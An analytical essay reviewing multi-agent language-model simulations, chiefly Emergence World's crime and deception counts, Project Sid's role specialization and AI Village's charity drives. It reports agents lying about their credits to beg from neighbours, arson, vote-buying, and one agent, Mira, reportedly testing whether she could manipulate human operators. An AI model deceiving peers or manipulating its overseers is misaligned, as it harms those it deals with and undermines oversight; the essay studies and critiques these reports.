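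Their records do contain false statements about the status of laws and proposals. In the mixed world, Flora announced that "Article 15" was active, although the town hall had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after a proposal failed, another agent, which had voted on it, claimed it had passed. The Town Hall Administrator, an invisible language-model agent that executes successful proposals, made a similar error when it marked a plan to create a new resident called Lux as implemented. Lux never appeared, while the surviving agents drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer.

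### Lies in the town without crime

Crimes are easy to count because each one requires a particular tool. Akkil and colleagues looked for dishonesty by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds, then checking the actions it flagged against the records of credits, votes and proposals.

The Claude world had the most confirmed deceptions. In a typical case, an agent told its neighbors that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed credits in its account. The check confirmed that 18 such claims were false. The count excludes 11 other flagged statements because they belonged to two declared experiments in which agents spread falsehoods to see how the town would react.

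The figure of eighteen is less dramatic than it sounds, because a lie told to five neighbors counts five times. All 29 flagged statements in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Grok world had 4 confirmed cases in about four days, nearly the same daily rate. The printed rules did not require honesty, except that the constitution required evidence for claims of progress. But an agent that begs for credits it doesn't need takes from others what they need to live, and the crime count does not include this.

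The classifier's flags also had to be checked against the records. Of the 28 statements it flagged as deceptive in the mixed world, the records confirmed the flag for 12 and contradicted it for 7, and the other 9 could not be checked. In some cases, the classifier had marked an agent's truthful report of another agent's theft or arson as a fabrication. Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but only one vote trade in their world went through, so counting statements instead of actions would have made that world look much worse.

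### Mira and Flora

Akkil and colleagues attribute 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed world to two agents, Flora and Mira, both of which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Avaz reports that the two formed a romantic relationship and set fire to buildings around the town. The relationship later broke down.

ThePrint, quoting the Guardian, reports that other agents responded by drafting an "agent removal act" on their own initiative, and that the required 70 percent then voted to remove Mira. Mira herself voted for the removal. According to the company, hers was the decisive vote, and she described it in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

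The Romanian report places the couple in the all-Gemini world. That cannot be right for the removal, because all ten agents there survived.

Akkil and colleagues call the vote a milestone and label it self-termination. In *The World that deleted itself*, the newsletter writer reamby objects that coverage has treated the vote as spectacle, and argues that the experiment's framing is a poor basis for interpreting it. In reamby's interpretation, the agent assessed a collapsing society and decided that leaving was better than staying.

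The evidence for that reading is a diary entry and a vote, both of which the model wrote in character. Fiction is full of doomed couples and last letters, and a model that has been playing one half of such a couple could easily continue the story that way. The prompt also steers agents towards romance, with an instruction in capitals to use physical interactions such as hugging, kissing and flirting. It does not steer them towards Mira's vote, since it gives living and thriving as the agent's ultimate goal. A few reruns from the day before the vote could show whether another Mira with the same history would vote the same way.

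The removal act is more interesting than the diary. The designers had given agents the power to delete another agent by vote, but no prompt called for using it against arsonists. The agents saw what Mira and Flora were doing, wrote a rule about it and applied the rule to one of them. The act is a better example of an invented rule than the Inaction Tax, and it is probably the closest these runs come to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, with disapproval and punishment for a breach. It is emergent in the strict sense, though the evidence is a single case.

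The company also reports that Mira began experimenting on the human operators, testing whether she could manipulate them with billboard posts, and says that nobody programmed this awareness of the simulation's limits. However, her assigned role is to run social experiments, set up trust tests and spread strategic information, so including the operators is a small extension of it, although the designers did not ask for this.

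### Claude agents among other models

No agent committed a crime in the all-Claude world, but the two Claude agents in the mixed world, Kade and Lovely, did. The company's post concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, which the paper calls normative drift.

Lovely committed no violations. Kade committed three, out of 4,122 actions in that world. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. By then, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice.

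In the all-Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. If Kade's violation rate had been the same in both worlds, a clean run of that length would still occur about a quarter of the time. The other nine Claude agents also had clean records, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But a simpler explanation than learning is that nobody in the all-Claude world burned down Kade's house, so Kade had nothing to retaliate for.

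The violations certainly arose from interactions between agents, and no prompt called for them, although Kade's role involves taking risks that others avoid. They don't show that Kade had adopted a new norm, because an agent that had learned to steal from its neighbors would presumably steal from some who had done it no harm. Over the same period, Lovely built a brick monument to the dead agents and published a statistical study of the town, both of which suit its role as the city's memory.

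The Grok agents changed much more. Violations made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the Claude pair in the same town as living among a high-violation majority. The first description fits their data better, since eight of the ten agents together committed only 21 of the 237 violations.

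The majority may have restrained the three Grok agents in the mixed world, but these agents may also have got into fewer fights because most of their potential victims ran on models that hit back less. In the Grok world, every punch landed on another Grok agent, which was likely to hit back, and the logs contain chains of punches, threats and thefts. Roles may also have mattered in the mixed world, since Blackbox, the Grok agent instructed to take what it can, committed nine of the three agents' ten violations.

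The researchers tried only one assignment of models to roles, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, Flora committed 114 violations and Mira 102, while Anchor committed only 3 despite a role that invites confrontation. Since all three ran on the same model, the gap suggests that something about Flora and Mira mattered, either their roles or their effect on each other.

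Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues' company reports in a post that the levelling off came when seven of the ten agents died, which casts doubt on their paper's suggestion that the change might reflect internal restraint.

### Whether instructions can hold agents over long runs

Akkil and colleagues draw a general lesson from all this, which they set out partly in the post and partly in the paper. It combines five claims:

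1. A ban in a prompt restrains a model only as far as its training makes it heed the ban.
2. Training cannot completely rule out a behavior that the model has any chance of producing.
3. Over weeks, agents meet pressures and messages that no test anticipated, so unlikely behavior eventually occurs.
4. In *Emergence World*, agents broke explicit bans, and agents on the best-behaved model did so once they lived among others.
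5. Developers should therefore make harmful actions impossible through software outside the model.

The first claim is true of the tools in this town. They let an agent set fire to any nearby building, and only the model's own choice could prevent it.

For the second, the paper cites a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2024) that prompts of limited length can draw out any behavior to which a model gives some probability. These prompts are adversarial, meaning that someone designs them to produce the behavior. The proof rules out a guarantee that an agent will never break a rule, but it doesn't show how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

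The third claim, about time, is therefore the crux. In *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, explains the effect of time by saying that the original safety instructions get lost in background noise over long chains of decisions. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* similarly reports the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

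This explanation fits the Grok world poorly. Its agents were punching and robbing one another within hours, so if the instructions failed there, they failed at once. The bans also could not drop out of an agent's prompt over time, because the software rebuilds the system prompt and includes the tool descriptions at every turn. As memories and grudges accumulate, though, they may give an agent more reasons to ignore the bans.

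The other worlds show some evidence of change over time. In the Gemini world, the classifier flagged about 37 actions a day over the first eight dates in the log and about 80 a day over the last nine. These raw flags include attempts and mentions of past crimes, and agents have more past crimes to mention as time goes on, so the true increase is probably smaller. In the Claude world, the classifier found nothing for the first nine days, and all 29 of its cases came after that. Although the Claude world had no crimes, it offers some of the best support for the company's claim that short tests miss things, but half a dozen episodes of dishonesty are limited evidence.

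Adding new agents with empty memories to a town on day 10 would separate the effect of time from the effect of being around the other agents. If the new agents were behaving as badly as the residents within an hour, long memories would not be the cause.

The evidence for the fourth claim is limited. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, but they do not say how many, and they published only one representative run of each. They report that the general character of each world was consistent across runs, while the numbers varied. This makes the peace in Claude's world and the collapse of Grok's more credible, but the episodes of Mira and Kade are still single events.

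The models are also not quite evenly matched, since one is mid-range and three are light. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle line, above the cheaper Haiku, while the paper refers to "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of the others. It nevertheless describes all four as comparable in cost. The Grok model was a version that answers without first reasoning step by step. The paper warns that each company's best model might behave differently.

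Some of the counts don't agree either. The post reports 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 arsons for Flora, but a later passage lists 56. Kade's three violations include a threat, which the paper's definition of crime excludes. These discrepancies don't affect the contrast between zero and several hundred crimes, but they make comparisons between, say, 0.04 and 0.07 percent rather pointless. The company released its prompts and logs, so others can recount the crimes.

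Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Angelo describes the company as an enterprise AI startup, and the company's post ends by calling for "formally verified safety architectures" as a foundation for autonomous AI. A firm that builds AI systems for businesses benefits if customers believe that prompts are not enough. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

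The company says in its post that the findings are not causal claims about the models, and Avaz reports that Nitta cautioned that they are not a direct forecast of the real world. These caveats fit poorly with the post's sentences about safe agents learning unsafe norms.

The fifth claim, that developers should block harmful actions in software, is sensible advice even without the other claims. If agents should never burn down the library, it is safer not to give them a tool for arson. But the study did not compare towns with and without such blocks, so it does not show how much they would help or what agents would do instead. Blocks also work only for actions that software can recognize. The Claude agents who pleaded poverty used the ordinary messaging tool, and removing it would also have stopped honest agents from asking for help.

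## Division of labour

In *Emergence World*, the designers decided which agent would be the conflict mediator and which would be the risk researcher. In an earlier experiment in *Project Sid*, Altera's researchers assigned no roles. They put 30 agents with identical descriptions into a Minecraft village and reported that within 20 minutes the agents had become farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths. If the agents sorted themselves into these occupations, that would be a good example of emergence in the strict sense. Whether they did depends on what counts as an occupation and on a few lines in the prompt.

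### Labels, lasting differences and dependence

Sometimes a role is only a label, such as the word "farmer" in a prompt or in a researcher's chart. Labels can have little effect. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini agents with various professional titles to agents without titles, and finds nearly identical performance.

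A role can also be a lasting difference in what agents do, as when one agent plants wheat all day and another digs for iron. Division of labour requires such differences, but it also requires some agents to depend on what others produce. The farmer and the miner divide labour if the miner eats the farmer's bread and the farmer uses a hoe made from the miner's iron, but not if each finds its own food and makes its own tools.

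Two games in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) illustrate the difference. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, one agent used about 69 percent of its choices to load onions and also did every later step. The other agent waited 72 percent of the time. The two behaved very differently, but neither put anything on the counter for the other to use.

The second game, Cleanup, has an orchard where apples grow only if someone keeps the river clean. Of seven agents, three collected 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one hardly moved. The eaters needed the cleaners, so this was division of labour. However, the researchers had given each agent its own add-on to the model, trained on the game itself. The roles came from that training, so agents that only read prompts would have to develop roles in some other way.

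Biologists often define division of labour without requiring that individuals depend on each other's work. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, which simulates animals that forage and nurse, defines it as each individual choosing tasks consistently while different individuals choose different tasks. This definition is reasonable for an insect colony, where nurses obviously eat what foragers bring home. In a Minecraft village, any agent can pick up its own food, so researchers have to check whether the agents depend on each other.

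### Measuring roles

Altera's researchers measured the variety of roles in a village by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents in a role, and the sum runs over all roles. If 30 agents split 10, 8, 6 and 6 among four roles, the entropy is about 1.97 bits, just under the maximum of 2 bits for four roles. With 27 farmers and 3 miners, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If all 30 agents farm, it is zero.

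The result depends on how finely one names the roles. In the Minecraft experiment, an agent that wanted to build an automated farm counted as an engineer, although the researchers concede that "farmer" would also have been correct. If five of the ten farmers above were relabelled as engineers, the entropy would rise from 1.97 to 2.30 bits without any change in what the agents did.

A bigger problem is that entropy ignores who holds which role. Suppose the 30 agents draw new roles at random every minute, in the same proportions. There are still about ten farmers at any moment, so the entropy is still about 1.97 bits, even though no agent has specialized in anything. To detect this, one needs the mutual information between agent and role:

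I(agent; role) = H(role) − H(role | agent)

The last term is the entropy of each agent's roles over time, averaged over the agents. The mutual information therefore measures how much knowing an agent's identity helps predict its role.

| Village of 30 agents | Role entropy | Average entropy of one agent's roles over time | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 10, 8, 6, 6; everyone keeps its role | 1.97 | 0 | 1.97 |
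| Same proportions, but agents swap at random | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 27 farmers and 3 miners; everyone keeps its role | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

These values assume long observation. If each random swapper were observed only once, each would appear to have a single role, and the mutual information would be 1.97 instead of 0. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, warns that such estimates are too high in small samples, and compares his results with shuffled data. In a village, one could shuffle the roles among the agents many times and count how often the mutual information is at least as high as the observed value.

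Biologists rescale the measure to run from 0 to 1 to compare groups of different sizes. A study of wasps, *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, reports separately how well the individual predicts the task and how well the task predicts the individual. In the first village in the table, knowing the agent is enough to predict the role, but knowing that the role is "farmer" still leaves ten possible agents. According to *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026), a study of image models, a rescaled score can also be close to 1 when one agent handles almost everything and the rest do very little, each in a tiny niche.

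*Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* instead uses a measure based on repetition:

D = q / (p₁² + p₂²) − 1

D applies to two tasks, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of choices that go to each. The numerator q is the share of choices in which an individual repeats its previous task, and the denominator is the share expected if individuals chose at random. If both tasks are equally common, individuals that always repeat their previous task score 1, and individuals that choose at random score 0. A high D shows that individuals stick to their tasks but not why, because agents following an instruction to continue with the same task would also score highly.

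None of these numbers measures how much the agents depend on one another. Researchers could measure this by counting what agents hand over to each other, or by removing an agent and checking whether the others' output falls.

### Thirty villagers with one description

All 30 agents in the *Project Sid* experiment began in the same village with empty inventories, the same two traits and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient community. They could take any action in Minecraft. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the software had the model produce a personal goal for each agent, such as mining oak planks for a shelter. Each agent could see its "social goal" when it decided what to do.

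After each run, the researchers used GPT-4o to infer each agent's role from rolling sets of five consecutive goals. For example, GPT-4o would label an agent a farmer if all five goals mentioned securing the village's food supply by farming. Goals arrived every few seconds, so each set covers less than a minute of the agent's activity.

Agents had different roles, and most kept them for most of the run. The researchers then changed only the community goal and did three runs for each goal. A village told to create a military society produced scouts and strategists, which the other villages lacked, and a village told to create an artistic society produced curators and collectors.

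The agents' actions also matched their roles. Artists kept picking flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared the ground, guards crafted fences, and fishers made fishing rods and boats. Because agents in 2024 often said one thing and did another, this is useful evidence that the labels the classifier assigned from their talk correspond to differences in behavior.

The size of these differences is harder to judge. The researchers adjusted the action counts within each role and across roles so that very common and rare actions would fit on one chart. As a result, an action that agents performed only a few times can look as typical of a role as one that took up half the day. It is also unclear whether the published action data come from three runs, as stated in the text, or from one, as stated in the chart's caption.

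Twenty minutes is also too short to show whether the roles last. It equals one Minecraft day by the researchers' own conversion, in which four hours equal 12 days in the game. An agent that farms all day may or may not keep farming the next.

### What the prompt asked for

The researchers published the prompt that produced the social goals, and it explains much of the result. It contains the community goal, the agent's traits, a summary of what other agents are doing, and the agent's current subgoal. These are followed by a question about whether the agent wants to change the subgoal, with the instruction to "Keep the same subgoal unless you dont have one or its already been accomplished."

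That line is an instruction to persist. An agent whose goal is to mine some planks will eventually have them and can move on, but one whose goal is to ensure a stable food supply can never quite finish, so if it follows the instruction, it will farm until the run ends. One of the published farmers has almost the same sentence five times in a row, with "continue" added from the third time on, as the prompt instructed.

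The prompt also contains the lines "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." The ban was probably added because the agents were bad at building, but its wording also implies that choosing a subgoal means choosing an occupation. The researchers still report builders, who crafted fences, despite the ban. Either some agents ignored it or GPT-4o classified fence-making as building, and both possibilities cast doubt on the precision of the role counts.

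Much of the list of roles came from the agents' memories, which gave the coordinates of farmable land, a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, a cave with coal, iron and diamonds, and a village square with a market and town hall. These places largely explain the farmers and miners. Guards, engineers and blacksmiths match none of them, so those roles came from what the model had learned about villages or about Minecraft. The scouts and curators show the direct effect of the community goal's wording, because nothing else had changed.

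The prompt shows the agent what the others are doing but contains no instruction to choose something nobody else is doing. An "efficient" community arguably implies spreading out, and I think most readers of the prompt would take it that way.

 

If 30 copies of one model spread over half a dozen occupations because each saw what the others were doing, their division of labour comes from their interactions rather than from roles assigned in the specification.

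### What the ablation can show

In runs without the social awareness module, which forms profiles of other agents, agents' roles were more alike and did not persist. This is evidence that agents with the module reacted to one another.

If the ablated agents were also instructed to keep the same subgoal, that instruction was not enough to make roles last. The paper doesn't include the prompt these agents received, so more than the summaries of other agents may have been removed. But the agents did produce social goals, since the researchers used those goals to classify them, and the simplest guess is that their prompt used the same template without the summaries.

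The ablated agents, which knew less about their neighbors, may have changed roles more often because they all played Minecraft as a lone player would, gathering wood, then stone, then iron. Each of these goals can be accomplished, so the instruction lets the agent move on, and agents that follow the same sequence will look alike. An agent that sees ten others gathering wood may instead choose an open-ended goal, such as feeding them, and the instruction would then keep it in that role. If this is right, stable roles required both the prompt and the other agents. The published goals of a few ablated agents would be enough to check this explanation.

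The ablation is decent evidence that something the module supplies contributes to both variety and persistence, but weaker evidence that the agents had to influence one another. The module also adds different text to each agent's prompt, which might be enough to make copies of one model answer differently. A good control would be to give each agent summaries recorded in a different run, so that the agents read equally varied text about neighbors who were not there to respond. If they still took up different occupations, reacting to real neighbors would be unnecessary for that variety.

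Deleting the line about keeping the subgoal would be even cheaper, and would show how long roles last when nobody asks for it.

The experiment was not designed to detect whether agents depended on one another. The researchers proposed three criteria for specialization: agents should choose and change roles freely, roles should arise through interaction and experience without explicit direction, and behavior should match the role. Thirty agents who each worked alone on a different activity could meet all three, provided they chose their activities after observing one another. The researchers don't report whether miners supplied blacksmiths or whether anyone ate the farmers' food. The agents' shared preference for working alone probably made such dependence less likely.

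So the experiment shows lasting differences, over one game day, with a prompt that encouraged them to last. It doesn't show division of labour.

### Newer agents without assigned roles

Nobody appears to have repeated the Minecraft experiment with a newer model, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether identical agents take up different work.

The closest parallel is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. According to Anthropic, the agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular types of flaw. Unlike Altera's villagers, these agents ran on models from 2026 and worked on a real task. But Anthropic gives no measure of the specialization, so it is unclear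 how many agents specialized, for how long, or how much they differed. The company also notes that the agents did not directly rely on one another's work. They did review each other's findings, but the prompt had asked them to.

By contrast, agents in other swarms in the same report often made the same choices. When 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents that were free to create anything impressive mostly chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by tracing light) or a compiler, even though they could talk to one another.

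*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap" that makes it hard for identical agents to divide work. Giving them public names or roles tells them apart but does not assign the work. Making the model's choices more random leads the agents to act differently, but still leaves them without a shared idea of who does what. They all have to arrive at the same division of the work, in which each agent has a different part.

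Removing assigned roles can also lead agents to all do the same thing. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) tested three open-weight models on mathematics problems, in teams that included a planner and an executor. With role descriptions, every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12 percent of first rounds. Without them, this happened in at least 84.6 percent of first rounds for every model, mainly because the planner solved the problem instead of planning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompt without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer. Roles did not improve the team's first answer, so in this case the agents lost little by all doing the same thing.

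Riedl studied a game that is harder when all the players do the same thing. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by raising their numbers, the total overshoots, and then they all lower them again. Groups of people reliably solve this by taking on complementary roles, where some adjust their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

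Riedl tested whether agents had become different from one another by checking if a statistical model fits the guesses better when it includes which agent made them. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences, such as some agents regularly guessing lower. Adding an instruction to think about what other agents might do also made the agents' contributions complementary. According to a later summary of the results in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups performed better only when their members differed and were aligned on the goal.

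In this game, the designers had to specify both the differences between agents and their attention to one another. Altera's agents started without individual differences, but their prompt directed their attention to others, and they could see what the others were doing instead of having to imagine it. That may be why they took on different roles without personas, while Riedl's agents needed them.

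*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), the largest study of self-chosen roles, also found that what agents see before choosing affects how well they perform. In one arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then picked its own role or stood aside. In another, all agents chose at once and knew only who had done what on earlier tasks. With eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, a judging model gave the first arrangement an average of 0.724 and the second 0.503, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Dochkina attributes the lower score to agents duplicating each other's roles. Letting agents announce their intentions before choosing raised the score only to 0.510.

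These roles varied but did not last. Eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and an index of how far agents kept their roles from task to task fell to about zero. Groups of 64 agents produced only slightly more names, 5,010, which suggests that the names reflected the tasks more than the agents. Entropy alone would therefore greatly overstate how specialized the agents were.

Roles did last in a different part of the study, where the stability index rose from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64. The software kept a growing skill profile for each agent and assigned subtasks by competence, so an agent that had done some security work would get more of it. Altera's prompt used a simpler version of this, carrying each agent's current subgoal forward with an instruction to keep it. A language model has no physical skills to build up and loses nothing by switching from farmer to blacksmith,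 which may be why roles persist mainly where designers store information that maintains them.

Some models may also be too weak to fill distinct roles. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), an automated search found no instructions for a planner or a critic that improved the results of a model with 7 billion parameters, so neither role ended up with instructions of its own.

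### Agents that need one another's work

Dochkina's agents in the fixed order had no lasting roles, but they did depend on the output of whichever agents came before them. In related tests with groups of 32, Dochkina removed either a random agent or the best-connected one. Quality recovered within one round, which would be harder for a human team that lost its only electrician.

Designers can also build dependence into the rules. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents on DeepSeek-V3 for 30 rounds. Agents needed three kinds of goods in combination, so a surplus of one could not make up for a lack of another. Each round, they discussed who should produce what, and then each agent divided its own labour among the goods. The software pooled each community's output and shared it out according to the agents' preferences.

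The division of labour became very stable, with a lock-in score of 0.972 when all agents had balanced skills and 0.985 when groups started with different strengths. The version with balanced skills is the better test because the designers had not decided who was good at what. Ji and colleagues ran each version five times. The division still became stable when they removed parts of the agents' psychology, such as the module for moral judgment.

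Yet pooling guaranteed that everyone would live off everyone else's work, and every round had a step for allocating labour. The biological simulation mentioned earlier found that resource sharing is sufficient for division of labour to emerge, and Ji and colleagues' agents may have needed little more than that. The agents still decided who produced what, but a run in which they keep what they make and can trade it would better show whether they come to depend on one another.

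Agents working on a software project depend on one another without any such rule, because one part of a program calls another. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some swarms were told only to form teams, some received a list of teams such as programming, art direction and play testing, and some had a chief executive who gave out assignments. The way a swarm was organised made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

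The company measured how much agents shared files by calculating what proportion of each agent's files had been written by other agents. Agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files but made conflicting changes, most of which never made it into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

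Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together. That may be too harsh, because programmers who divide their work sensibly also keep to separate files. One writes the combat system, another writes the map, and neither edits the other's code. This division succeeds if the map and the combat system then work together. The quality of the games suggests that they often didn't, but counting how often agents' code called other agents' code would test this better than measuring shared authorship.

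The best example of agents relying on one another also comes from Minecraft, two years after Altera's villagers. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents at Google DeepMind whose goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 605 deaths. Their instructions assigned no roles and contained no strategy for the game, but included the line that "the players decide how to share the work".

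Ten minutes into the game, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within a minute, auratian answered with a different plan, and the group soon settled into roles: gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame went underground for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the next part of the game.

Later they needed Eyes of Ender, which are made from two ingredients, each dropped by a different monster. While janesick found the fortress where one of these monsters lives, the other three built low shelters to hunt the other and put the 15 pearls they collected in a shared chest. When auratian drowned while carrying all 12 finished Eyes, two agents sent bulicame the exact location and the time left before the items vanished, and bulicame recovered them with two and a half minutes left.

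This meets the requirement of dependence far better than anything reported from the 2024 village, but the roles may not have lasted. The agent that began by gathering food later destroyed six of the ten crystals that kept healing the dragon, and the one that went to find diamonds struck the final blow. The agents seem to have divided the work again at each stage rather than taken up occupations. Faldor and colleagues describe the roles without measuring them, but they recorded all 2,783 programs the agents ran, so someone could calculate the mutual information between agent and activity for each stage and for the whole run.

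The model's training explains part of the teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon has extensive knowledge of Minecraft, which presumably includes how human teams split up the work. The instruction to share the work also made some division likely. But no prompt specified who would smelt iron. The agents settled that by proposing, disagreeing and giving way in the chat, so the assignment of tasks, though not the idea of assigning them, is emergent in the strict sense.

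It is unclear whether dividing the labour helped. There was only one run, and Faldor and colleagues mention a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent also killed the dragon, on a harder setting but with 37 ready-made tools for playing the game. A run with four Argon agents that could neither chat nor read each other's notes would show how much of the result depended on teamwork.

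## Assigned goals and the goals agents pursue

The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon spent 27 hours on the task their designers had set, but agents don't always stay on task. In August 2025, the agents in AI Village had a week to complete as many online games as they could. According to AI Digest, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 spent the entire week scrolling through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet.

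o3 may have dropped the assigned goal for one of its own, it may have been bad at using a browser, or it may have believed that it needed the spreadsheet for the games. These explanations imply different things about what o3 would have done if someone had given it the spreadsheet.

### Goals of agents and goals of groups

An assigned goal is the aim designers give an agent or group. A pursued goal is the aim that best explains how the agent or group used its time and resources. A subgoal is something an agent pursues because it is supposed to help with a larger aim, such as building a donation page for a fundraiser. Subgoals make pursued goals hard to identify, because one can describe almost any activity as a step towards something else. For example, a spreadsheet of donors might help raise money, but that explanation becomes less plausible if the agent keeps reformatting the spreadsheet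 and no donations arrive.

A goal that every member of a group has is not necessarily a group goal. In June 2025, AI Digest told each agent in the Village to open a merchandise store and said that the most profitable store would win. The agents all pursued profit, but each for its own store.

To justify ascribing a goal to a group, one would want to see its members put much of their effort into it, try another route when the first is blocked, and correct members who stray. BBC Science Focus mentions one such correction in Project Sid's Minecraft society, where agents persuaded a restless farmer to keep feeding the group instead of leaving to go on adventures.

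Agents can help one another without having that as a goal. During the games competition, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied their choices. AI Digest reports that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When it repeated the competition without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried. The higher scores therefore depended on interaction, but the agents who announced their games may only have been reporting their progress, as helpful models tend to do.

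When agents stop pursuing an assigned goal, it helps to ask what would make them return to it. The examples below come from AI Digest's accounts of the Village.

| Explanation | Example | What should bring the agents back |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Agents typed an email's subject line into the field for the recipient | An easier interface or a more capable model |
| Distraction | A visitor asked o1 to play Wordle, and it did | Removing the visitor |
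| False belief | Agents planned an event around a list of 93 contacts that did not exist | Convincing evidence that there is no list |
| Goal change (a possible case) | Agents kept documenting software bugs after staff told them to hold debates | None of these |

The explanations can also combine. An agent that misclicks often enough may conclude that its computer is broken and spend its time trying to get it repaired.

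### How AI Village assigns goals

Agents in the Village have their own computers, a group chat and a Google workspace. Between April and December 2025, AI Digest ran 19 models there and gave them 16 goals, with a new one every one to four weeks. According to Asterisk, the Village has since grown to 27 agents in 2026 and runs for eight hours a day, up from the original two.

At the start of a session, the software gives the agent a prompt containing its identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. The agent reasons and then takes one action, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it has to decide what to add to its memory. When the file grows too long, the agent continues with a summary instead.

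An agent that ignores its goal under this arrangement has probably not forgotten it, since the goal is in the prompt. But the prompt also contains the agent's memory file, which may be full of half-finished documents and unsolved problems from earlier weeks. AI Digest's staff seem aware of this, because when they announce a new goal, they suggest that agents record in memory that the old one is done.

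The Village has only one copy of each model, so nobody can tell whether an odd habit comes from the model or from that copy's history. Many details come from the project's timeline, whose summaries were drafted by Claude models and carry a warning that they may be inaccurate.

### The same charity drive, a year apart

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible for it. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984 (usually rounded to $2,000). In April 2026, AI Digest assigned the same goal to newer agents, who raised $510 from 17 donors.

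| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Later arrivals | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 |
| Length | 38 calendar days | 23 calendar days |
| Hours on the timeline | 66 | 93 |
| Could visitors write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |

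The newer agents did the work at least as well. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, credits them with several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and attributes the lower total mainly to changes in the audience. Viewers gave most of the money in 2025, and fewer people watched in 2026. With the chat closed, visitors could no longer prod the agents or help them. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then.

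The rules had also changed since the first team worked. After agents sent a wave of unwanted emails in late 2025, staff prompted them not to contact strangers unasked. Staff later added a tool for requesting permission, but a bug caused it to lose every request on its first day.

Money raised is therefore a poor measure of how hard the two teams pursued the goal. A more informative measure would be the share of their actions aimed at people who might donate. The 2026 agents might score poorly on this, because they promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, who are unlikely to have money. They had spent the previous week on social platforms for agents and kept using them for the fundraiser. On one of these platforms, ClawPrint, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

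The agents also misunderstood what they were trying to beat. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that they celebrated passing a benchmark of $232, which they mistook for the previous year's total. On day 13 a staff member gave them the real figure, and one agent immediately told its teammates to aim for more than $2,000. They had raised $300 by then and added $210 over the remaining ten days, so the correction did not speed up donations. It probably did change their work, since they then built games and a donors' question page, but staff had also urged them to be more creative, which may have been the reason instead.

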